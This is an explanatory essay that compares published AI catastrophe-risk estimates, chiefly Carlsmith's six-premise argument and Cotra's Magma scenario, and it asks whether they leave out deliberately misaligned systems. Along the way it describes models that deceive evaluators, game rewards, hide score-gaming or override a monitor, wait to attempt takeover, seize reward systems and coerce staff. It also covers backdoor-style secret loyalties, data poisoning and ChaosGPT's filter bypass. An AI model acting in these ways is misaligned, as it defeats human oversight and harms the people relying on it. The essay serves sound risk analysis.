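# Why published AI risk estimates assume developers who try to align their systems

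## Background: accidental and deliberate routes to a misaligned AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the objectives its developers intend. A misaligned system competently pursues other objectives, which is different from pursuing the intended ones badly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudges a share price, that mistake does not make it misaligned. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation.

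Much misaligned behaviour would cause only nuisance or local harm. The worry about catastrophe centres on power-seeking, meaning an AI system's efforts to gain or keep power, such as money, computing resources, access to other machines, influence over people, or the ability to stay switched on. Enough power-seeking could end in an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, by force or otherwise. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes this as a possibly violent uprising or coup.

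"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term. It means an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. It overlaps with takeover but is not the same thing. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI could kill everyone without any AI system being in control, and Carlsmith treats whether losing power to AI systems would amount to an existential catastrophe as a separate step in the argument.

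### How training can produce an objective nobody chose

Developers train current AI systems on scored attempts at tasks rather than writing in their objectives by hand. A human judge or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes this as black-box trial and error. At the end, the developers know that the system performs well, but they mostly do not know how.

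Training can accidentally reward deception when the person judging a system's answers is wrong. Karnofsky once wrote that relations between the sexes were bad before agriculture, and he asks the reader to suppose that he was mistaken. A system in training gives him the correct answer with good evidence, and he marks it down. He then marks it up for giving the answer he already believes. Over many such questions, the system could learn to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully, as he intends, or it could learn to work out what he will believe and say that. Both rules get the same score when he is right, but the deceptive rule scores higher when he is wrong. The scores therefore favour deception overall, although he never wanted it and may never find out that he rewarded it.

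Penalties for lying do not straightforwardly fix this. A judge can penalise only the deception he notices, so training may leave better-hidden deception in place. The problem also extends beyond question-answering, since a system that carries out plans can earn a high score by making a project look successful.

The argument does not depend on an AI having human feelings, though words like "objective" and "deception" may suggest them. Karnofsky prefers "aim", and explains it with the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue calculated where its moves would lead and picked the ones that fitted a path to checkmate. In that sense it aimed at checkmate, without desiring it the way a person desires food.

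The argument that an AI with odd aims would seek power rests on the observation that power is useful for nearly any aim. A system that has been switched off will not achieve its aim, whatever it is, and more resources usually help. Carlsmith points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it away. This is a toy setting, though, and Carlsmith adds that the trainers were not trying to discourage this behaviour and that it is unclear how much the agents planned. The experiment supports the claim that an AI can learn to grab resources when it is rewarded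 for something else, but it is poor evidence about what a system would do if its trainers were working to prevent that.

The argument about the two rules has a similar gap. It shows which rule scores better, but not that training will find that rule, much less that the rule will lead to an attempt at takeover. Karnofsky also starts by assuming that developers take no specific countermeasures.

There is some evidence from real systems, mostly about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the developers did not want, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named the spread of reward hacking into something more general as the main foreseeable way for its training to produce dangerous goals. It did not consider this a major risk in Claude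 Opus 4.6, the model the report covered. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews the company's August 2026 assessment, Anthropic later trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. The model then gamed its scores in settings beyond those it had trained on, and when researchers told it that they would check for this, it often tried to hide the attempt or override the monitor. It still looked fairly well aligned in contexts that contained nothing like a score or a grader.

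That result fits the first half of Karnofsky's story fairly well, because score-chasing spread and concealment came with it. It gives little support to the second half, in which the AI develops broad and dangerous aims. Because the researchers trained in the habit on purpose, the experiment can show what such a habit leads to, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

### The same result on purpose

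An employee of an AI company who has access to the training data could slip in examples that reward the model for quietly favouring the employee's interests and behaving normally the rest of the time. The company might then test the model, find nothing wrong, and deploy it. Researchers call such a hidden disposition a secret loyalty.

The model that learned to deceive from Karnofsky's ratings is an example of unintended misalignment, because it pursues objectives its developers did not want as a by-product of training. The employee's model is an example of deliberate misalignment, because someone intentionally trained it to pursue objectives that its legitimate overseers or the public would reject. The two could be hard to tell apart from the outside, since either might mislead the company's testers or seek more access than it needs. They differ in how they became misaligned, and someone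 stands to gain from the deliberate misalignment.

Deliberate misalignment is also narrower than misuse. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen is misusing it, but the chatbot has no hidden objective and is no longer dangerous once the person stops asking.

Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction in its August 2026 assessment, which, Mowshowitz reports, calls misalignment "engineered" if someone caused it on purpose and "naturally emerging" if nobody did. Engineered misalignment includes data poisoning, the planting of corrupting examples in a model's training data. Mowshowitz raises a case that is hard to classify, in which someone deliberately introduces a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally causes a catastrophe. Whether this case counts as deliberate depends on whether one sorts by how the flaw got in or by what the person intended, and anyone who wants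 to exclude deliberate cases from an analysis has to choose one.

In the February report, Anthropic acknowledged that data poisoning or other intentional sabotage of training could substantially change a model's alignment, and that it could not definitively rule this out despite its protections.

### Deliberate misalignment among the other risks

A widely used map of the subject comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the sources of catastrophe into four:

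| Category | Type of cause | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Intentional | Bioterrorism, propaganda, deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Militaries or companies that cede control to AI systems under competitive pressure |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Leaks, thefts, weak safety culture |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Flawed objectives, power-seeking, deception |

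Deliberate misalignment belongs mainly in the first row, malicious use, where Hendrycks and colleagues discuss people who build AI agents with dangerous goals and release them. Their example is ChaosGPT. About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent instructed to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan over long periods or hack computers, so the threat came to nothing. It is still hard to dismiss as evidence that somebody will try, because the attempt took a matter of weeks and needed no access to an AI company.

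The category covers a wider range of motives than its name suggests. Some people would release a dangerous agent out of resentment or a wish to kill. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that others might do so because they see AI systems as humanity's rightful successors, or because they have grown attached to a chatbot and think it deserves freedom. People with either of these last two motives need not see the release as an attack.

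Two quirks of the scheme matter when comparing it with other texts. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "accidental" for failures of organisations, and put what most writers would call accidental misalignment, such as the model that learned deception from bad ratings, in the last row, labelled "internal". They also use "rogue AI" both for that last category and, under malicious use, for a system a malicious actor might build, so the same kind of system appears in two rows, depending on how it came about.

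The case of the disloyal employee is harder to classify because a secretly loyal model, unlike an agent that somebody sets loose, serves one particular person well. It is closer to concentration of power, another danger that Hendrycks and colleagues list under malicious use, in which a small group uses AI to entrench its control over everyone else.

### What a risk estimate leaves out

A published estimate of the risk from AI is usually one author's subjective probability, reached by weighing arguments, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. Carlsmith calls his own figure highly unstable, and Karnofsky notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%. Companies tend to describe the risk in words instead. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. By the release of Claude Fable 5.1,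 it had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition separating the two ratings.

When estimates are this rough, what they cover matters at least as much as the number. Suppose two people both say 10%, but one means human extinction from any cause involving AI this century, and the other means a takeover by 2070 by systems that nobody meant to be dangerous. Only the first estimate has to allow for the employee with the secretly loyal model. A reader who takes the second estimate for the whole risk would be mistaken, however carefully the number was chosen.

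An author can leave out deliberate misalignment by choosing a definition that excludes it, stating an assumption that it won't happen, saying it is out of scope, or not mentioning it. The three texts most important to this report use the first three methods between them.

Carlsmith's report estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend, so it excludes systems built to seize power, however likely such systems are. Cotra's essay assumes a well-intentioned company that works hard on everyday safety, takes only basic steps against a takeover, and loses control of its model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assesses the danger from one model's own actions and states at the outset that it does not address threats in which intentional harm by humans plays a central role.

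Silence is the hardest of the four to interpret. When someone gives only a percentage for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, readers can't tell whether they counted deliberate misalignment, set it aside, or never thought of it.

The three texts therefore do not all assume developers who try to align their systems. Cotra assumes a modest effort, and presents this low level of precaution as a starting point for discussion, not as a prediction. Carlsmith requires only that the designers did not intend the power-seeking, so they may have tried hard to align the system or hardly at all. Anthropic describes its own models and safeguards, and it excludes a class of threats, whatever other developers may be doing.

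Because of this difference, the two texts give different kinds of probability. Carlsmith's figure is a joint estimate, meaning the probability that a catastrophe happens and happens by a named route, such as unintended misalignment. Cotra's conclusion is a conditional estimate, meaning the probability of a catastrophe if some assumption holds, such as that developers try to align their systems. A joint estimate for one route cannot exceed the total risk, because other routes can only add to it. A conditional estimate can be higher or lower than the total. Cotra's imaginary company may be more careless than real ones turn out to be, which would make her conclusion too pessimistic, but it also has no disloyal employees, which could make her conclusion too optimistic.

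## Carlsmith's report: risk from power-seeking that designers did not intend

Carlsmith wrote the 2021 report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was trying to work out how much AI should matter to its funding. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the team wanted to set out its views on AI so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff could follow them, and then either accept them or show where they went wrong. The report suits that aim because it splits one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can find the premise responsible and substitute another number.

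### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Planning systems make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategically aware systems understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having more power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it is not strategically aware because it models only the board.

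The premises are that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
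5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

Premises 1 and 2 cover APS systems built for any purpose. A dictator's machine for conquering a neighbouring country could be an APS system, and the dictator would have a strong incentive to build it. Premises 3 and 4 are restricted to "unintended" power-seeking, which Carlsmith also requires to result from problems with the system's objectives. Premise 5 has the same restriction because it concerns only the power-seeking described in premise 4.

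### What counts as misaligned

Carlsmith starts from the broad challenge of making AI's effects good, just and fair, or at least not catastrophic, but leaves much of it out of the report. A narrower challenge is getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. Carlsmith calls behaviour that departs from those intentions unintended.

Carlsmith leaves the idea of what designers intend vague, but assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting a proper attempt at shutdown are generally unintended. That assumption is safe for an ordinary software company, but not for people who would deliberately build a dangerous system, since they may want it to steal or cause harm.

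Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from the system's objectives rather than from incompetence. He has no rigorous test for telling the two causes apart and relies on intuition.

Premises 3 and 4 concern misaligned power-seeking, which is narrower still because the behaviour must also aim at gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs the electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, supplies only one of them. This behaviour is misaligned and could do serious harm. It would become power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted attempts to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not resist correction.

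The report also defines two standards of alignment. A fully aligned system would not behave in a misaligned way on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system does not do so on any input it will actually receive. For example, an AI managing a warehouse is not fully aligned if it would copy itself to outside servers upon learning that the owner planned to replace it. But it is practically aligned if it never learns of such a plan and otherwise behaves well. Carlsmith's probabilities use the practical standard, applied only to power-seeking, because what ultimately matters is how deployed systems behave.

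An input here is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers meant it to use. Changing the system's weights does not count. Carlsmith compares the system to a soldier, who can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. So if a thief steals a model and retrains it to attack people, the original may still have been aligned.

All of these definitions depend on what a system's designers intended, so a system that seizes power because its designers wanted it to is aligned in Carlsmith's sense. This is consistent with his footnote about an AI that faithfully shares a bad designer's goal.

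### From six guesses to 5%

Carlsmith gives the premises these probabilities. The right-hand column multiplies them one at a time.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Unintended power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
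| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the figure the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, especially if developers keep selecting systems for good behaviour without controlling their objectives directly. He is less sure that practical alignment will be so hard. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and developers can limit what a system can do and where they use it. A system could get deployed by pretending to be aligned, but it would have to care enough about the future to want deployment, and would have to fool people watching for deception.

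Premise 4 involves a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Governments and companies would have strong reasons to prevent damage on that scale, and they would probably have had warning from smaller failures. Carlsmith still puts the probability at 65%, because the world contains many developers with very different levels of caution and he is pessimistic about international coordination. He gives premise 5 a probability of 40%, allowing for the possibility that the world brings the problem under control after such a disaster. He admits he has not thought very much about premise 6.

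The numbers are much less exact than they look in the table. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Long arguments can also bias the result downward, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and each extra premise lowers the product. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. He doubts this check is worth much, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

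Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, which he revised to about 4% on reflection. This only weakly confirms Carlsmith's estimate, since any fault in the premises would affect both results.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised the estimate to above 10%, without new figures for the premises. Moderate changes to the premises could produce such a rise. Treating premises 1 and 2 as certain and leaving the others alone gives 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or just under 10%. Greater pessimism about alignment could have had the same effect, and the note does not show which change was responsible.

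By November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic, Carlsmith put a "double-digit" probability on the technology that such companies are building destroying humanity's future. This is not clearly an update of the 5%, because he gives no 2070 deadline or premises for the new figure and does not explicitly restrict it to power-seeking that designers did not intend. More recently, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith used figures such as a 50% chance of extinction, but only in a toy model of two countries racing to build superintelligence.

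### Careless and ambitious developers count

Carlsmith looks at what decision-makers believe about a system, and what they stand to gain from it, to explain why they would deploy one that turns out to seek power.

Decision-makers may believe a system is safe because they tested it too little, because their tests were weak, because the system deceived them, or because they reasoned badly. They may also suspect that it is unsafe and deploy it anyway. The possible gains Carlsmith lists include profit, prestige, the thrill of discovery, cures for diseases, staying level with a competitor, and power for themselves, their company, or their country.

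Because power is on that list, the report does not exclude developers with bad motives. Its estimate covers a politician who deploys an AI to win an election, if the AI then seeks power in ways the politician did not want. The estimate excludes this case only if the AI does what the politician asked.

One reason developers may deploy risky systems is that they collect the profit while everyone shares the danger. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, although emitters rarely suffer much or soon from their own emissions, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the developer too. He does not think fear of that outcome will be enough to prevent risky deployments. A single deployment may add very little to the overall risk, and people have often risked their lives for glory, military victory or an ideology. A developer who slows down to work on alignment may also lose ground to a rival who does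 not. And as more developers become able to build these systems, the chance grows that at least one will be overconfident or unusually willing to gamble.

Carlsmith does not treat a race to the bottom on safety as inevitable. Drug companies gain from being first to market, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. Developers also have commercial reasons to prevent harm. A cleaning robot that might kill the cat would be hard to sell, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs. Carlsmith therefore worries less about systems that obviously misbehave than about useful ones that pass their tests.

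Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to use systems that might seek power with an imaginary breed of chimpanzee that is smarter than humans. Scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and winning political strategies, but in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food. During a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to use them anyway. As people found more uses for them, the chimpanzees would have more opportunities to take power.

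The estimate therefore covers both careful and careless developers, including any who foresee unwanted power-seeking and deploy the system anyway. Carlsmith puts premise 4 as high as 65% partly because of careless developers, so the 5% probably overstates the risk he thinks would remain if every developer made a sincere and competent effort. He gives no separate figure for that case.

### What the figure leaves out, and why

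Suppose someone who regards AI systems as humanity's rightful successors builds one to take over the world, and it succeeds, causing more than a trillion dollars in damage and permanently removing humanity from power. This case still does not satisfy premise 4, because the designer intended the power-seeking.

Much of Carlsmith's reasoning would not carry over to systems deliberately designed to seek power either, so an estimate of that risk would need its own premises. Premise 3 concerns the relative difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems, which hardly matters to someone who wants an unsafe one. There is also no need to argue that a system with flawed objectives will come to find power useful, since the designer made power the objective. Lost sales and fear of death discourage ordinary developers but would have less effect on someone who wants the catastrophe.

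Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that nobody found attractive might get out before anyone chose to deploy it. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In a footnote to that adjustment, he excludes scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI systems that empower human actors in the wrong ways.

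The wording of the headline figure can obscure this. A commenter on the forum post that announced the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, noticed that Carlsmith gives about 5% both to catastrophes in which all six premises hold and to catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking in general. The commenter objected that this implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Whether or not that confidence is justified, the 95% includes any future in which a small group takes over the world with AI systems that do exactly as they are told, so it is not the probability that AI turns out well.

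Carlsmith starts from designers' intentions, though he concedes that those intentions might be bad. His stated reason is that if people cannot get AI systems to behave as their designers intend, this is a substantial barrier to good outcomes more generally.

This is a convincing reason to study unintended behaviour. A well-meaning government is in trouble if its AI systems ignore its instructions, even if everything else goes right. But the argument is about what a good outcome requires, not how often designers will have bad intentions, so it does not imply that deliberate cases are rare or impossible to estimate. Solving the problem would also help malicious designers by making their systems more reliable.

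Carlsmith says at the outset that he is not addressing which interventions could lower the risk, or how they compare with work on other issues. He therefore does not make the further argument that unintended misalignment deserves the attention because researchers can do more about it.

In discussing premise 6, Carlsmith also writes of "unintentional" disempowerment, by which he means disempowerment that humanity did not intend. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, provided that people choose it knowingly and the systems do not force it on them. Premises 3 and 4 concern the designer's intentions. These differ from humanity's in the case of the person who builds humanity's successor, because that person intends an outcome that almost nobody else has chosen.

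Carlsmith leaves deliberate cases out of his estimate, but he does not dismiss them. In the 2025 post, he counts research on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden with Rose Hadshar, among the achievements of the Open Philanthropy team that he came to lead. In the later essay, he treats concentration of power as a serious danger separate from loss of control, and worries that international limits on AI development could make that danger worse. This looks like a division of labour, though he does not give it as his reason for the 2021 definitions.

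### The same restriction in a review of the evidence

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) adopts Carlsmith's focus on misaligned power-seeking and assesses how strong the evidence for that risk is. The review starts from two dangers on the agenda of the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. One was misuse, where AI helps a bad actor with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Hadshar treats misaligned power-seeking as a type of loss of control and sets misuse aside.

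A system built to be dangerous fits neither description well, because it does more than help an attacker and its builder never tried to align it with the public's values.

Hadshar's definition of misalignment could have included such systems. Carlsmith compares a system with its designers' intentions, whereas Hadshar claims that some capable systems will develop goals "misaligned with human goals". An AI that someone had trained to exterminate people would surely qualify. But the review considers only two ways for misaligned goals to arise, and both are accidental. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, which differs from what they wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it after deployment. Hadshar's claim about power-seeking then applies only to systems that are already misaligned.

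An appendix to the review pairs these claims with Carlsmith's premises. His premise 3 corresponds to Hadshar's claim about misalignment, but premise 2, on the incentives to build and deploy APS systems, has no counterpart. The review is therefore mostly about how AI systems behave, with little on why developers might take risks.

Hadshar finds strong evidence of specification gaming, including a database of more than 70 examples. In one, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and the agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, to collect more points. Another example, from outside the laboratory, harmed people. Developers trained a healthcare screening system to predict costs, and because less money was spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. None of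 the known examples was catastrophic, and Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether specification gaming will ever be extreme enough to threaten humanity's survival.

The evidence for goal misgeneralisation was weaker, and all of it came from demonstrations. In one, researchers trained an agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. This shows that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from very uniform training, but not that this will happen under realistic conditions.

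For power-seeking, Hadshar cited mathematical proofs that, in certain simplified settings, most reward functions favour keeping many options open. Hadshar also found demonstrations in toy environments, but no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world, and judged the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The review drew partly on interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. It also predates results such as Anthropic's reward-chasing experiment with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

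The scope of Hadshar's review limits its conclusion to systems that become dangerous by accident. ChaosGPT, an agent whose creators told it to destroy humanity, involved neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralisation, so it is not evidence for or against that conclusion.

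## Cotra's scenario: a company that wants safety and still loses control

Carlsmith's estimate covers developers with every degree of caution, while Cotra's 2022 essay follows one imaginary company, Magma, whose intentions and precautions she specifies. Magma wants to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could bring about a qualitatively different future by speeding up science and technology. Cotra thought such AI could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years, and she argues that a company like Magma would probably lose control of it.

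### The assumptions

Cotra concludes that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over, provided that three assumptions all hold:

1. Racing forward: AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
2. Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far: companies can get to that point by applying one familiar training method to larger models and harder tasks.
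3. Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Under the second assumption, the company trains a single large neural network on many kinds of task, such as writing software, playing games and forecasting. Much of the reward comes from people's judgements.

Cotra finds the second assumption plausible enough to explore in a scenario, though she does not defend it in the essay. She adopts the first and third without claiming to believe them. In her experience, conversations about the chance of a takeover tend to drift towards how people would respond to warning signs, or whether anyone would build such powerful systems at all. Fixing both answers lets her ask what the training would produce if nobody went beyond the obvious safety measures.

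Still, she does not think these two assumptions are far-fetched. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and that everyone else will feel some pressure to build it first. The least cautious developers may pull ahead, so actual safety efforts could be about as naive as Magma's. The authoritarian government matters to this argument only as a competitor, regardless of what it might want its AI to do.

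The story also depends on Magma's good intentions, which Cotra describes as part of the naive safety effort. Magma wants its model, Alex, to be safe and aligned with the interests of the company and of humans generally. It does not want Alex to lie, steal from customers, break the law or promote hatred, and its leaders check the model against safety and ethics standards before deploying it.

Cotra's third assumption combines good intentions with low effort, but the two can vary independently. A well-meaning company could take elaborate precautions, and so could a would-be dictator who wants to keep control of a system meant for a coup. Assuming good intentions lowers the risk estimate, while assuming low effort raises it.

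### How Magma trains Alex

Cotra imagines Alex working at an ordinary computer, receiving an image of the screen and typing keystrokes. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate how a person would use the computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more reward.

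Alex gets a higher reward for solving a mathematics puzzle quickly and correctly, and for writing code that runs well and that reviewers consider good style. When it gives business advice, its reward depends on both how promising the advice sounds and how well things go when people follow it. Magma also tries to teach good conduct. In some games it gives Alex a seemingly unnoticed chance to cheat, then gives a much lower reward for winning by cheating than for losing honestly.

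When Magma's researchers find bad behaviour, they try to train it out. If Alex answers certain questions deceptively, they write more questions that invite the same deception, penalise the deceptive answers, and then test Alex on questions they had held back. They can also hire more thoughtful evaluators, require Alex to explain its choices, or create situations in which lying appears advantageous and penalise Alex for lying. Cotra expects that, with these measures, eventually no test the researchers can set up will show Alex behaving deceitfully, illegally or harmfully.

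Magma would therefore have a product it could sell, and its staff could sincerely believe they had acted responsibly. This is a large part of why Cotra thinks the scenario matters. A company would anyway take the measures that make a model commercially and politically acceptable, and she argues that these measures leave the risk of takeover in place.

### The training game

By the end of training, Alex would understand what it is and what outside forces shape it, which Cotra calls situational awareness. She describes a range from video game characters, which show no sign of it, through laboratory mice and dogs to schoolchildren, and Alex would be further along than any of them. She compares Alex to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades.

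Magma could hardly prevent this. Alex spends much of its training working with people and being judged by them, and Magma wants it to do machine-learning research, which requires knowing how people train systems like Alex. Hiding the relevant facts would make Alex much less valuable.

Alex would then be able to work out when honesty would lower its reward, as it would with Karnofsky's evaluator, who marks down a correct answer because he believes the opposite. Cotra gives the example that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun. She assumes that Magma's evaluators have mistaken convictions too. People also tend to underrate rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many people. Alex could therefore earn a high score by making a supply chain more efficient from day to day while leaving it more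 exposed to a rare but severe shortage.

Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good and as safe as possible, and disregards what its trainers want whenever that conflicts with getting more reward.

Magma's precautions change which behaviour earns Alex the most reward. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex gains by finding what they still overlook. If Magma sets up tempting situations as tests, Alex gains by working out whether it is in one. Plain honesty would match playing the training game only if training contained no situation in which Alex could recognise that deception would earn more reward.

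One objection is that honesty might be simpler or more natural for a network to learn, so training would settle on it despite the slightly lower score. The versions of this objection that Cotra has heard have not convinced her. She considers it risky to bet that training is powerful enough to produce an outstanding scientist but not to find a strategy that reliably scores higher than honesty.

At this stage the harm is modest. Students, consultants and politicians also shade the truth to please the people who judge them, and Cotra does not regard that alone as an imminent danger. She worries about how a system with this strategy would behave once people could no longer understand what it was doing.

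### From deployment to takeover

Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research and development. The copies design better chips and AI software, and earn money that Magma spends on more hardware. Magma can then run more copies, and more capable ones, which speeds up the research again. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex based on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

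Cotra argues that Alex's best strategy now changes. Suppose it still pursues reward. As long as humans control the rewards, it will sometimes get less than the maximum, because they need to give higher rewards for better work and they make mistakes. If Alex controls whatever determines the reward, it can get the maximum permanently. Depending on exactly what it pursues, it might seize the data centre that stores the score, coerce the people who enter it, or give them false records showing that it did the job well.

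Alex may instead have picked up other goals, much as humans came to want money and prestige although evolution selected them for reproduction. Cotra expects a takeover in that case too, because Alex could pursue almost any goal more freely if humans could not retrain it.

Cotra allows that Alex might genuinely want to help people. Even then, Alex would have had to manipulate its evaluators during training to earn as much reward as its rivals. Many other goals would have led to the same behaviour and the same scores, so there is no particular reason to expect that training would produce a wish to help.

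Magma might catch a model making an early attempt to escape its control. Under the naive safety effort, staff would penalise the attempt heavily and train the model further against similar behaviour, and they would then see less of it. But they could not penalise a takeover that succeeded before they noticed, so the training would favour a model that waited for a better opportunity.

Cotra argues that more capable models would not solve this problem. Such a model is more likely to understand that it should not produce racist text and to apply that lesson in new settings. But it is also better at pursuing reward in new settings, including those where taking control would earn the most reward.

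### How well the story holds up

Cotra calls her claim narrow but strong, and she is not confident that even the narrow claim is right. She thinks the story is very unlikely to happen in exactly this form. She expects AI to develop more gradually, with more division of labour among models and no sharp line between training and deployment. She thinks the story's simplifications do not affect the high-level conclusion unless they change one of the three assumptions.

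The early part of Cotra's scenario has some empirical support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says early evidence suggests that more capable AI systems are more likely to exploit the feedback process. Cotra would predict this, and it counts against the hope that the problem fades as models improve. The same report describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user, but says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

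There is less evidence for the later part of the scenario. The early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to pursue reward still looked fairly well aligned in situations where nothing resembled a score, which is mild evidence against reward-seeking taking over everything a system does. Stronger evidence either way is hard to get because, as Cotra points out, nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to overthrow humanity. A model that behaves well in every available test might be safe or might be waiting for such a chance, so people who disagree about takeover can keep citing the same good behaviour as support for their views.

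In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a central part of the problem, which is whether a model might perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He calls this scheming, and puts its probability at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than humans and built with ordinary methods much like Magma's. This estimate is lower than one might expect from Cotra's essay.

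He gives two main reasons why scheming might not happen. Scheming requires extra reasoning, which may hurt a model's performance and so lead training to select against scheming. Scheming may also fail as a strategy, because training could keep changing the model's goals before the model acts on them.

The 25% does not directly contradict Cotra's "more likely than not", because a scheming model may never get a chance to take over, and a model that cares only about reward might attempt a takeover without scheming. Carlsmith also thinks the risk rises as models become more powerful, and Cotra's first assumption is that companies keep building more powerful models. But his estimate shows that someone can take much of her set-up seriously and still doubt that training would usually produce a model with a long-term plan to gain power.

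### What Karnofsky's companion pieces change

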